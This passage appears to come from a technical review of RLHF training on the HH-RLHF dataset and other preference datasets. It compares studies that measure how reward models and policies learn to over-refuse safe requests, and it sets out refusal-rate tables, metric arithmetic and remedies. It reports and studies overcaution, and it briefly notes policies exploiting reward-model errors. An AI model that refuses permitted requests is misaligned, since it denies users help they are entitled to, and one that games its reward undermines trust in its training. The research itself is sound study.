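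Bai and colleagues supported this by following one 52-billion-parameter policy through training and scoring its replies to held-out red-teaming and helpfulness prompts. Its scores on red-teaming prompts rose into the upper tail of the reward model's scores for replies in the comparison data, while its scores on helpfulness prompts stayed in the ordinary range. They expected such an assistant to be very hard to red-team but not very helpful.

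The upper tail of the scores was probably easy to reach, because few of the winning replies in the red-teaming data were thoughtful refusals, so a flat refusal could outscore most of the winning replies.

Collecting more data the same way would not have helped much, because conversations that continue from the worse reply almost never show a good assistant dealing with a persistent user.

Bai and colleagues partly solved the over-refusal problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. The prompts used at this stage need not match the reward model's training data. In one case, they used 137,000 prompts from the dataset and 369,000 written by a language model. Changing the mix of prompts doesn't change the reward model, so at least some of the over-refusal must have come from how they trained the policy.

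The policy produces all its responses from one set of weights, so a habit it learns on red-teaming prompts can spread to other prompts. The mix of prompts wouldn't matter in the ideal solution, where the policy finds the best response to each prompt separately, but training stops well short of that. Training on more requests for help counteracts the spread. Bai and colleagues don't say how much this change reduced over-refusal. Crowdworkers preferred the final assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though this comparison didn't use adversarial prompts.

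Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, report similar behaviour with a very different reward. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on harmful and harmless prompts together, using an automated safety score for the harmful prompts and a separate helpfulness score for the harmless ones, so no single reward had to represent both criteria. They still needed the harmless prompts to keep the model from collapsing into refusals, and the safety of its answers levelled off early in training.

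Kim and Kumar also found that behavior rewarded on one kind of prompt can spread to another, even when the rewards are separate. Their method included a reward for exploring harmful ideas in the model's reasoning before it gave a safe answer. The reward applied only to harmful prompts, but in one version the model's reasoning about harmless prompts also became more harmful, and its answers to them became less helpful.

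### Training small models on the whole dataset

Chehbouni and colleagues measured over-refusal directly in three older models, GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They chose these models because none had gone through extensive safety training, so any refusals they learned would come from HH-RLHF. They trained each model to imitate the winning responses for one pass over the data, then trained it with DPO for two more passes.

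They used three versions of the dataset. The first had only the helpful pairs, the second had all the pairs, and the third left out every pair whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". Leaving these out removed about 4% of the training pairs. They then sampled 25 responses to each XSTest prompt.

| Model | Training data | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
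|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpful pairs | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 Large | All pairs | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 Large | Identity terms removed | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful pairs | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | All pairs | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Identity terms removed | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful pairs | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | All pairs | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | Identity terms removed | 21.4% | 59.3% |

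Adding the harmless pairs raised refusals of unsafe prompts by 43 to 62 percentage points and refusals of safe prompts by 16 to 34. The models therefore learned to distinguish the two, but poorly. They still answered more than a third of the unsafe prompts.

The harmless pairs clearly helped on a different test, in which the models continued toxic text. With only helpful pairs, GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 54% of these prompts. With all the pairs, that share fell to 16%. It fell from 65% to 44% for Pythia and from 60% to 49% for OPT.

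Tanwar and Atanasova's pooled reward model and Chehbouni and colleagues' policy both started from GPT-2 Large, so they can be roughly compared. The reward model scored the refusal higher for 40% of XSTest's safe items and 88% of its unsafe ones. The policy refused 34% of the safe items and 61% of the unsafe ones. Although the tests differ, both models refused or favoured refusing a large minority of the safe requests.

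To test whether refusals depended on which group a question mentioned, Chehbouni and colleagues put each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe XSTest prompts. GPT-2 Large trained on all pairs refused 92% of safe questions about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with the word "young" and 20% of those with "older". "Young" and "older" are more common in the helpful split.

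Removing identity terms from the training data lowered refusals for almost every group, but it also made the models refuse fewer unsafe prompts. The difference between the two refusal rates in the table went from 28 points to 26 for GPT-2 Large, from 37 to 38 for OPT, and from 28 to 22 for Pythia. The filtering seems to have made the models refuse less overall without making them better at recognising which requests were safe.

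### Many of the refusals were confusion

Chehbouni and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "i am a computer program". This method doesn't distinguish refusals for safety reasons from apologies for not understanding.

The sample responses include clear examples of the second kind. When asked how to terminate a contract, the Pythia model trained on all pairs apologised, said that it didn't understand, and asked the user to rephrase. The version trained on helpful pairs answered the question. GPT-2 Large similarly failed to understand a question about how Skynet wiped out humanity in the *Terminator* films. After training on all pairs, 20% of its outputs contained the word "sorry", compared with 0.1% after training on helpful pairs alone.

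A confused reply helps a user who wants to end a contract no more than a refusal does, so this is still a loss of helpfulness. But because confusion can pass for refusal, the models are probably worse at recognising danger than they appear in the table. When a user asked about the general process for liquidating a group of people, GPT-2 Large again apologised for not understanding, which a phrase detector would count as a correct refusal.

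Phrase matching also misses refusals with unusual wording, and it can count an answer that begins with an apology as a refusal. The researchers stopped each response after 50 tokens, which leaves little text after an apology to check.

### A larger model that barely changed

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found almost none of this damage. The researchers trained TÜLU 2 13B, a version of Meta's Llama 2 that already followed instructions well, with DPO on 158,530 HH-RLHF pairs. In a second comparison, they used 60,908 of the pairs to train one policy with DPO and another with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that uses a separate reward model.

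| Training on HH-RLHF | Safety | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Reasoning | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.6 | 47.8 | 45.1 |
| DPO, 158,530 pairs | 93.1 | 45.4 | 65.6 | 46.0 | 43.6 |
| DPO, 60,908 pairs | 93.4 | 46.6 | 60.0 | 47.6 | 44.2 |
| PPO, 60,908 pairs | 92.8 | 47.0 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 45.9 |

Training on the full set slightly improved safety and instruction following, greatly improved truthfulness, and lowered reasoning and coding by less than two points. PPO, the only method in the table that uses a pooled reward model, improved every score shown. An assistant that had started refusing ordinary requests would be unlikely to get better at following instructions.

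These results don't rule out more refusals of borderline requests, though, because of how the safety score works. It averages XSTest with ToxiGen, a test of whether a model writes toxic text about particular groups. For XSTest, Ivison and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines the share of refusals that were justified with the share of unsafe prompts that the model refused:

F1 = 2 × unsafe refused / (2 × unsafe refused + safe refused + unsafe answered).

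TÜLU 2 scored 85.3 on XSTest before this training. Because ToxiGen can contribute at most 100 to the average, the policy trained on 158,530 pairs must have scored at least 86.2. This slight improvement could hide a substantial rise in over-refusal. XSTest has 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, so an assistant that refuses 80% of the unsafe prompts and 6% of the safe ones has an F1 of 85.3. If it then refuses 95% of the unsafe prompts and 20% of the safe ones, its F1 rises to 86.4, even though it refuses more than three times as many safe prompts.

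Chehbouni and colleagues' results would also look like progress on F1, even though an assistant that refuses every prompt would score 62. Based on their refusal rates, adding the harmless pairs raised F1 from about 0 to 60 for GPT-2 Large, from 3 to 54 for Pythia and from 2 to 64 for OPT.

So part of the disagreement between the two studies could come from their different metrics. They also detected refusals differently. Ivison and colleagues tried phrase matching but found GPT-4 more reliable, because modern models refuse in too many ways for a fixed list of phrases to catch.

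The starting model probably matters too. The small models had to learn from HH-RLHF both how to act as an assistant and how to decline a request, and they began by imitating the dataset's winning responses. TÜLU 2 could already do both, and Ivison and colleagues applied DPO without the imitation step. With 13 billion parameters, TÜLU 2 may also be better at telling red-teaming prompts from ordinary ones, as larger reward models are.

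A tighter restraint on the policy doesn't seem to explain the smaller change. Ivison and colleagues set DPO's constant to 0.01, compared with 0.1 in the other study, and a smaller constant lets the policy move further from its starting point. Their learning rate was half as high, but they trained for three passes instead of two. Nobody has run both starting models through the same training and the same test, so we don't know how much each difference contributed.

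### Over-refusal without conflicting labels

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, show that an assistant can learn to refuse too much even if all its training pairs follow one criterion. They taught eight pretrained models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to follow general instructions. They then trained each on PKU-SafeRLHF pairs in which a safe response is preferred to an unsafe one, so no labels favoured helpful compliance over safety.

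They repeated this with several training methods, including DPO, identity preference optimization (IPO) and their own method, Suan. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the winner and loser grows, so training always pushes to widen it. IPO sets a fixed target for the gap and penalises anything larger. Suan pushes less on pairs the model already ranks correctly and keeps the probabilities of both responses close to the starting model's.

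The table gives averages over the eight models. OR-Bench is a second set of safe prompts that sound dangerous. HarmBench contains malicious prompts, and its column shows how often the models responded unsafely.

| Training | XSTest safe prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused | HarmBench attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions only | 4% | 2% | 40% |
| DPO | 25% | 32% | 5% |
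| IPO | 7% | 4% | 26% |
| Suan | 7% | 4% | 12% |

DPO increased refusals of safe XSTest prompts about sixfold, to a rate similar to those Chehbouni and colleagues measured. Over-refusal can therefore occur without conflict between the criteria. It can also occur when training starts from a model that follows instructions, which weakens one explanation of why TÜLU 2 changed so little.

The differences between the methods are the clearest evidence here for over-optimisation, because only the loss changed while the starting models and preference data stayed the same. Models trained with IPO over-refused less than those trained with DPO, but they also learned much less about safety. Suan had the same over-refusal rate as IPO, with fewer than half as many successful attacks. Some of DPO's extra refusals therefore seem avoidable, although its models were still the safest in the table.

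Over-optimisation also occurs with a separate reward model. Bai and colleagues split their comparison data in half, trained one reward model on each half, and used only one of them to train a policy. The two models gave the policy similar scores up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting that model's errors. The test measured reward in general, not refusals.

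### The prompts and the labels

Bai and colleagues' remedy and Chehbouni and colleagues' filtered dataset both suggest that training prompts are a cause of excessive refusal, but neither isolates their effect. Bai and colleagues describe their improvement only informally, and Chehbouni and colleagues' filtering removes the labels and responses of pairs with identity terms along with the prompts.

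*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) tests the choice of prompts more directly. The researchers extracted "refusal triggers", the wording that leads a model to refuse, from harmful training data and created 248 matching benign examples. Adding these to safety training led to much less over-refusal than adding about 22,000 benign examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, without comparisons or a reward model.

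If this carries over to reinforcement learning, the type of helpfulness prompt matters more than the number of prompts. Training on a question about roasting squash does little to teach the policy to explain how to kill a Python process. We would also expect this if the policy over-refuses prompts because they resemble red-teaming prompts.

The evidence that label quality is a cause is more indirect. The small models' confused apologies closely resemble the unhelpful responses that make up nearly half of the harmless winning responses. In an example from *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2025), a user asks whether morning or night is better for stealing from a convenience store. In the winning response, the assistant says it isn't familiar with stealing convenience store items.

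A model could learn such replies by copying them. Li and colleagues trained three Pythia models and Llama-7B on part of HH-RLHF and tested them after each step. Most of the increase in agreement with stereotypes and most of the loss of truthfulness came from imitating the winning responses, before PPO or DPO began. They didn't measure over-refusal, but Chehbouni and colleagues' models went through the same imitation step, so some of those models' apologies may have come from it and not from the comparisons. Testing the models between imitation and DPO would show how many of the apologies did.

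A direct test of label quality would replace the confused winning responses with clear, polite refusals, keep the prompts and training method the same, and measure over-refusal again. None of these experiments does that. The data could also include comparisons in which a refusal loses because the request was safe. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's technical report on an open model, describes such data for a reward model. For safe prompts, the developers paired a normal, safe answer with a deliberately produced over-refusal and labelled the answer as the winner. For harmful prompts, they labelled the safe response as the winner.

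### What would isolate pooling

Chehbouni and colleagues compared a policy trained on the helpful pairs with one trained on all pairs. The second policy trained on pooled data, but it was also the only one to receive any harmlessness training. A policy trained on the harmless pairs alone might well refuse even more. The experiment therefore shows that adding this harmlessness data causes over-refusal, but it doesn't show that pooling it with the helpful data makes over-refusal worse.

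To measure the effect of pooling, researchers would have to train two policies from the same starting model, on the same prompts and comparisons. One would use a pooled reward model, and the other would use a helpfulness reward model on helpfulness prompts and a harmlessness reward model on red-teaming prompts. If the two policies were equally safe but the pooled one refused more safe requests, pooling would be responsible. The policy trained with separate reward models might also refuse too much, because the harmlessness model would still favour refusals, and these could still spread to other prompts.

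DPO cannot provide this test because it has no separate reward model to replace. It also trains on the responses in the dataset, so it can make a refusal more likely even if the policy would almost never have written one. Reinforcement learning cannot easily do this. Over-refusal after DPO is therefore uncertain evidence of how a pooled reward model would affect the same assistant.

Bai and colleagues trained their early assistants with pooled reward models, and those assistants refused far too much. Ivison and colleagues also trained a PPO policy with a pooled reward model, and it showed no obvious harm. Neither study includes a matching policy trained with separate reward models.

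## What changes when helpfulness-only datasets join the pool?

Developers of general-purpose reward models often combine HH-RLHF with other public preference datasets, most of which reward helpfulness or general quality. In UltraFeedback, four language models answer each of about 64,000 prompts, and GPT-4 rates the answers for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. SHP pairs comments on the same Reddit post and treats the more popular one as preferred. In HelpSteer, people rate responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. None of these labels directly rewards avoiding harm.

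Adding helpfulness-only datasets reduces the harmlessness comparisons' share of the pool and brings in many more prompts of the kind people ordinarily send to an assistant. The change in share is easier to measure, but the content of the new prompts probably affects refusals more.

### How far the harmless share falls

*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of each dataset in a mixture used to train a reward model based on Llama 3 8B.

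| Source | Pairs | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 | 40.1% |
| UltraInteract (reasoning problems) | 161,927 | 19.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 115,396 | 13.6% |
| SHP | 93,301 | 11.0% |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,156 | 5.9% |
| HelpSteer | 37,131 | 4.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 26,874 | 3.2% |
| Three smaller datasets | 24,155 | 2.8% |
| Total | 848,965 | 100% |

Adding the 42,537 harmless pairs from the released HH-RLHF files raises the total to 891,502. Harmless pairs make up 4.8% of that pool, compared with 26.5% when HH-RLHF is the whole pool. In a batch of 512 pairs, the size Dong and colleagues used, about 24 would be harmless pairs, compared with about 136 with HH-RLHF alone.

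The harmless share is probably larger if we count prompts instead of pairs. UltraFeedback yields more than five pairs per prompt, because each of the four answers can be compared with the others, while almost every HH-RLHF pair in the mixture has its own prompt. If that also holds for the harmless pairs, they would supply about 11% of the prompts, so the reward model would train on a wider range of red-teaming prompts than their 4.8% share of pairs suggests.

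### Why the share among similar prompts matters more

In the idealised case described earlier, the gap between the scores for complying and refusing depends on h(x), the share of helpfulness labels among prompts that the model treats like x. Adding hundreds of thousands of recipes and coding questions doesn't change h(x) for a request that sounds dangerous, unless the model treats some of them like that request.

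Suppose the model groups 1,000 HH-RLHF pairs with the question about killing a Python process, and 600 of them have harmlessness labels. The table shows how the gap changes if a developer adds about 700,000 helpfulness pairs, which is roughly how many pairs in the mixture above come from neither HH-RLHF nor PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Change to the pool | h(x) | Gap | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | −0.41 | Refuse |
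| 700,000 helpfulness pairs, none on similar prompts | 0.40 | −0.41 | Refuse |
| The same, but 500 of the pairs are on similar prompts | 0.60 | 0.41 | Comply |
| None on similar prompts, and each harmless pair counts seven times | 0.09 | −2.35 | Refuse |

Five hundred well-chosen pairs, less than 0.1% of the pool, reverse the ranking, while 700,000 others have no effect. The last row shows that undoing the dilution by counting each harmlessness pair seven times would restore their original share of about 26.5%, but would also make the model favour refusing this safe request much more strongly than before.

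New data can also weaken a correct preference for refusal. If 950 of 1,000 pairs on requests for help with a crime have harmlessness labels, the gap is −2.94. Adding 1,000 pairs on similar requests from a source whose labels favour the more informative answer would raise h(x) to 0.525 and the gap to 0.10, so complying would score slightly higher than refusing.

The overall share of harmlessness comparisons still has some effect in practice, because one set of weights produces all the scores and most updates to it would now come from ordinary prompts. Small models should lose more accuracy from this, since their accuracy depended more on the mix within HH-RLHF.

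An experiment with assistants supports the idea that ordinary data doesn't prevent excessive caution on borderline requests. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 general instructions and up to 2,000 safe responses to red-teaming requests, most of them refusals. With all 2,000 safety examples, which made up 9% of the data, the model did as well on general instructions as one trained without them, but it responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 safe XSTest prompts. They suspect that the training data had too few examples like those in XSTest. They trained on single responses rather than comparisons, so a reward model might behave differently.

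### What developers did with the harmless split

Dong and colleagues list HH-RLHF without naming a split, but they appear to have kept only the helpful one. Their 115,396 pairs are about 2% fewer than the released helpful files contain and 28% fewer than the full release, whereas their cleaning removed only about 10% of the data overall. Response lengths also fit the helpful split. Preferred responses average 82 tokens and rejected ones 74, compared with 85 and 77 in Chehbouni and colleagues' figures for that split. Including the harmless pairs would lower those averages to about 73 and 70.

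Dong and colleagues took safety comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF instead, without giving a reason. One possible reason is that 88% of the winning responses Chehbouni and colleagues audited from the harmless split were unhelpful or harmful. PKU-SafeRLHF labels helpfulness and safety separately, but Dong and colleagues don't make clear which label decided the winner when the two disagreed. Their mixture may therefore still contain some of the conflict that dropping the harmless split would otherwise have avoided.

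Ivison and colleagues used both splits. Their version of HH-RLHF has 158,530 pairs, and the helpful split has only 118,263, so at least 40,000 of the pairs must be harmless. For a mixed reward model, they cut HH-RLHF down to 60,908 pairs and combined it with UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and three other sources:

- Stack Exchange, with answers ranked by votes
- Nectar, with responses ranked by GPT-4
- PRM800k, with correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems

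If they sampled HH-RLHF evenly, the mixture had about 16,000 harmless pairs, or 6% of its 259,851.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, mixed eight datasets, including PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. They describe HH-RLHF as covering both helpfulness and harmlessness, so they probably kept both splits. But they used only single-turn conversations, which must have removed most of HH-RLHF. This may have improved the harmless split, because red-teaming conversations tended to get worse after the first turn. They also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses, which makes it harder for a reward model to use length as a shortcut.

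More recent reward models differ in how they handle harmlessness data. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, trained on eight datasets from Dong and colleagues' collection, so they probably left out the harmless split too. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) kept the whole split because they were studying the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Nvidia's developers created new pairs in which the rejected response is an over-refusal.

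### Scores on safety tests

Reward models trained mostly on general-quality labels can do little better than guessing on RewardBench's safety tests. Dong and colleagues report a score of 55.0% for UltraRM-13B, an earlier reward model they use to represent a mixture of HH-RLHF, SHP, UltraFeedback and comparisons of summaries. Their own model, trained on the mixture in the first table, scored 87.8%.

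They credit the extra safety data and a stronger starting model, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. UltraRM started from Llama 2 13B, and their model started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant. When they prompted Llama 3 8B Instruct to pick the better response, it scored 71.3%. So perhaps half of the 33-point difference could have been achieved before any preference training, although picking the better response is a different task from scoring each one.

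Ivison and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they changed only the training data. They trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters on either UltraFeedback alone or their mixture.

| Reward model | Ordinary chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Older test sets | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 74.3 | 49.3 | 52.2 | 65.0 | 67.9 | 61.0 |
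| 13B, mixture | 97.2 | 61.2 | 85.9 | 78.1 | 73.7 | 79.8 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 96.4 | 60.5 | 63.7 | 74.8 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| 70B, mixture | 94.4 | 52.2 | 83.3 | 65.9 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

At 13 billion parameters, the mixture improved every score. At 70 billion, safety rose by 20 points but difficult chat and reasoning each fell by 8 or 9, so the overall score barely changed. Ivison and colleagues suspect that noisy Stack Exchange data caused the loss on reasoning, because most of those tests involve code and the larger model had more capacity to fit the noise. The harmless pairs are a less likely cause, since they have little to do with code.

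The harmless pairs are the obvious explanation for the gain on safety, but nobody trained the same mixture without them. Nectar may also have contributed, because Ivison and colleagues found that training an assistant on Nectar alone with DPO raised its safety score as much as training it on HH-RLHF did.

Safety data probably made up only 6% of this mixture and 3% of Dong and colleagues', yet both produced reward models that scored above 80% on safety. We would expect this if safety data's share among similar prompts matters more than its overall share. However, the published safety scores combine tests that reward refusals with tests that reward answers, so they don't show whether the models also favoured refusing safe requests.

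The loss function can matter as well as the data. Ye and colleagues reached 91.1% on safety with Llama 3 8B after adding penalties for relying on features such as length and flattery. An ordinary reward model from Dong and colleagues' project, trained from the same starting model on similar data, scored 87.8%. Some of the ordinary model's safety mistakes may therefore come from relying on surface features of the responses rather than from a shortage of harmlessness comparisons.

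### Little of the gain reached the policy

Ivison and colleagues used the four reward models in two ways. They trained TÜLU 2 13B with PPO on UltraFeedback prompts. They also sampled 16 responses to each test prompt from TÜLU 2 without this training and kept the one the reward model scored highest. The table's XSTest F1 scores come from the second method, and its other results come from PPO.

| Reward model | XSTest F1, best of 16 | Maths problems after PPO | Average of all tests after PPO |
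|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 84.6 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 86.2 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 86.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 85.6 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

Switching to the mixture slightly lowered the policy's average score at both sizes. At 70 billion parameters, the largest reported loss was on maths problems, but the policy did better on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following.

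The large gains on RewardBench's safety tests also had almost no effect on XSTest. At 13 billion parameters, the safety score rose by 34 points but F1 on XSTest rose by less than 2, and at 70 billion, F1 fell slightly. TÜLU 2 already scored 85.3 with no reward model. If it refuses a dangerous request in nearly all of its 16 responses, even a poor reward model will usually pick a refusal. PPO also made little use of the reward models' safety judgements, because UltraFeedback's prompts were not collected to provoke harm.

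Wen and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy only partly predicts the quality of policies trained with it. They trained ten reward models on versions of their mixture with different amounts of label noise, then used each in turn as the true standard for judging policies trained with the others. The rank correlation between reward model accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for choosing the best of several responses and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of quite different quality.

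Dong and colleagues also trained a policy with their reward model, using prompts from general, reasoning and helpfulness datasets. They tested the policy on conversation, knowledge, maths and code but did not measure refusals, so we can infer little from the 87.8% on safety about how it handles dangerous or borderline requests.

### Some sources carry their own view of refusals

A dataset collected without a safety criterion can still reward or penalise refusals. The best example is Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers enter prompts and vote for the better of two models' responses. Ivison and colleagues trained TÜLU 2 with DPO on two releases of these votes and on various other datasets.

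| DPO training data | Pairs | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.8 | 44.2 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | 92.5 | 45.2 |
| Stack Exchange | 500,000 | 92.6 | 44.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 91.9 | 52.8 |
| SHP-2, a larger version of SHP | 500,000 | 90.4 | 45.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 20,465 | 67.3 | 50.8 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | 34,269 | 58.1 | 50.7 |

The size of a source is a poor predictor of its effect on safety. Half a million pairs from Reddit or Stack Exchange changed the safety score by less than two points, but about 20,000 Chatbot Arena votes lowered it by more than 24. Reddit and Stack Exchange questions seldom involve a choice between complying and refusing, whereas Chatbot Arena users can ask for anything and often see one model answer while another declines.

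Ivison and colleagues infer that the volunteers generally prefer more toxic responses. A simple dislike of refusals could also explain much of the drop, because half of the safety score comes from XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers safe ones. The other half comes from a toxicity test. If TÜLU 2's toxicity score had stayed the same, its XSTest score would have had to fall from 85 to 18 to bring the average down to 58.1. That could happen if it stopped refusing most unsafe requests. The published averages don't show how much each score fell.

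Training through a reward model reduced the effect. With the 2023 votes, the safety score was 79.4 for PPO and 67.3 for DPO, which trains directly on the winning responses, including any harmful ones.

The prompts make a difference even when the annotator is the same. GPT-4 labelled all of UltraFeedback, but training only on the prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, lowered the safety score to 87.5. That subset is a third the size of the full dataset, which may have contributed to the drop.

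Length could also count against refusals, even if the data contains none. In the versions of these datasets that Dong and colleagues used, winners average 280 tokens and losers 211 in UltraFeedback, and 174 and 89 in SHP. In PKU-SafeRLHF, winners are slightly shorter than losers, at 70 and 75. A reward model that learns from the larger sources to favour length would tend to score a short refusal below a long answer. Dong and colleagues found an average correlation between length and score of 0.19 for UltraRM and 0.06 for their own model. They think theirs may be lower partly because they added datasets whose winners are shorter.

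### Ordinary data can also improve a safety model

For Llama 2, Meta trained separate helpfulness and safety reward models, but mixed both kinds of data into each. Meta trained the helpfulness model on all of its helpfulness pairs and an equal amount of data from its safety pairs and public datasets. It trained the safety model on all of its safety pairs and Anthropic's harmless split, with helpfulness data making up 10% of the mixture.

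Meta found that this 10% of helpfulness data was especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe. Such pairs made up 47% of Meta's safety data, and choosing between two safe responses depends largely on which is more helpful.

| Reward model | Meta's helpfulness pairs | Anthropic's helpful pairs | Meta's safety pairs | Anthropic's harmless pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 63.2% | 72.0% | 62.8% | 71.0% |
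| Safety | 56.2% | 55.4% | 64.5% | 74.7% |

The helpfulness model, which was trained on a broad pool despite its name, came within 4 points of the safety model on both sets of safety pairs. The safety model was 7 and 17 points behind on the helpfulness pairs. Meta trained separate models because it expected the two criteria to conflict, but these results suggest that one model trained on a broad mixture would have lost little accuracy on safety. They don't show how such a model would have handled safe requests that sound dangerous.

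Meta also saw no harm from adding public datasets and kept them in the hope that they would help the reward models generalise. Similarly, Bai and colleagues found that adding comparisons of summaries did not reduce large models' accuracy. But the Chatbot Arena results suggest that adding a source with many dangerous requests and votes against refusals would do more harm.

Bianchi and colleagues trained a small model to predict how harmful a response was, using only conversations that red-teamers had rated from 0 to 4. The model gave high harmfulness scores even to normal answers to ordinary instructions. They then added 2,000 examples from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations with an assistant, and labelled them all harmless. The new model gave low scores to ordinary answers, and its results on dangerous requests followed much the same pattern as before.

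This reward model learned from ratings of single responses rather than comparisons, so it was not a pooled reward model in the usual sense. Since every OpenAssistant example had the same label, it may have learned to recognise ordinary requests without learning to judge the answers. But it also gave low scores to responses about safe physical actions, such as cycling instead of driving to reduce pollution. The researchers had matched these with dangerous instructions in the same format, such as blocking a car's exhaust pipe with a potato, so the wording alone was less of a clue.

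## Can one reward model be made to hold both criteria?

A pooled reward model has to infer the criterion from the prompt, and it scores each response with a single number. Developers can give it the criterion as an input, let it output more than one number, or change the labels so that the two criteria conflict less often. Researchers have tried all three, but they have seldom tested the resulting reward models on safe requests that sound dangerous.

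### Telling the model which criterion applies

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024) describe a conditional reward model in *InternLM2 Technical Report*. They built it for InternLM2, a family of open language models from Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners. They put a different system prompt, an instruction at the start of the model's input, before each kind of preference data. The score then depends on the system prompt c as well as the request x and the response y, so r(x, y) becomes r(x, y, c). For the question about the empty house next door, the model can satisfy both labels by scoring the informative answer higher under one system prompt and the refusal higher under another.

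The reward model started from a version of InternLM2 that already followed instructions, including system prompts. It trained for one pass over as many as 2.4 million pairs, covering dialogue, summaries, code, mathematics and other kinds of writing. Cai and colleagues also changed the Bradley-Terry loss. If P is the probability that the model gives to the labelled winner, the loss for a pair is

L = −(1 − 2 × max(0, P − ½))² × log P.

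The first factor is 1 when the model ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the right ranking. At a score gap of 1 in the right direction, this factor cuts the loss from 0.31 to 0.09, and at a gap of 3 the loss nearly vanishes. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly or with low confidence. A second term keeps scores between −5 and 5.

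The 7-billion-parameter reward model was trained with and without the system prompts to measure their effect. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs.

| Test pairs | Without system prompts | With system prompts | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF helpful, base stage | 73.3% | 75.1% | 1.8 |
| HH-RLHF helpful, online stage | 64.5% | 67.0% | 2.5 |
| HH-RLHF harmless, base stage | 72.5% | 73.2% | 0.7 |
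| Summaries | 68.3% | 75.4% | 7.1 |
| SHP (Reddit replies) | 69.2% | 75.8% | 6.5 |
| PRM800k (maths solutions) | 72.1% | 77.2% | 5.1 |

Accuracy rose on every test, but the harmless pairs gained least, and their 0.7-point gain could be chance. This pattern fits the theory, because it is usually clear from a red-teaming prompt that the label depends on harmlessness, so a system prompt that says so adds little. A Reddit question and a question from the helpfulness task can look alike, even though popularity decided one label and a crowdworker's judgement decided the other, so the system prompt adds information about the criterion that the text lacks.

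UltraRM-13B scored 37% on the same harmless pairs, so it usually ranked the more harmful response higher. InternLM2's reward model scored almost twice as high even without system prompts. Training data seems to affect a reward model's harmlessness judgements far more than a system prompt stating the criterion does.

The test also made it easy to choose the system prompt, because every pair came from a dataset of known type. During policy training, Cai and colleagues add the system prompt that suits the query's domain before the reward model scores a response. The policy never receives this prompt. A person or a classifier therefore has to decide which domain each query belongs to. If a question about killing a Python process is assigned to the safety domain, the reward model will score responses by the harmlessness standard and may favour a refusal, just as a pooled model might if it misclassified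 the question.

Suppose, as before, that 90% of helpfulness labels favor answering such a question and 65% of harmlessness labels favor refusing. A well-fitted conditional model would then put answering ahead by 2.20 under the helpfulness prompt and behind by 0.62 under the harmlessness prompt. To avoid sorting queries, a developer could score every response under both prompts and average the scores, which would put answering ahead by 0.79. The developer would have to decide how much weight each criterion deserves, but could change the weights later without retraining the reward model.

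Averaging also relies on judgements that the training data may not include, such as how harmless two squash recipes are. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's models did badly on such unfamiliar cases even though the criterion was part of their input.

The method otherwise adds little overhead. Cai and colleagues chose it partly because additional reward models require more computation and slow training. It needs only a record of where each pair came from, which HH-RLHF's separate files provide.

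### Predicting a spread of scores

Many datasets don't record which criterion each annotator applied. Two annotators may read the same instructions differently and apply different criteria without anyone knowing. *Distributional Preference Learning* proposes a method of the same name for this situation. Its reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each response, and the range should be wide when one criterion favours the response and the other penalises it.

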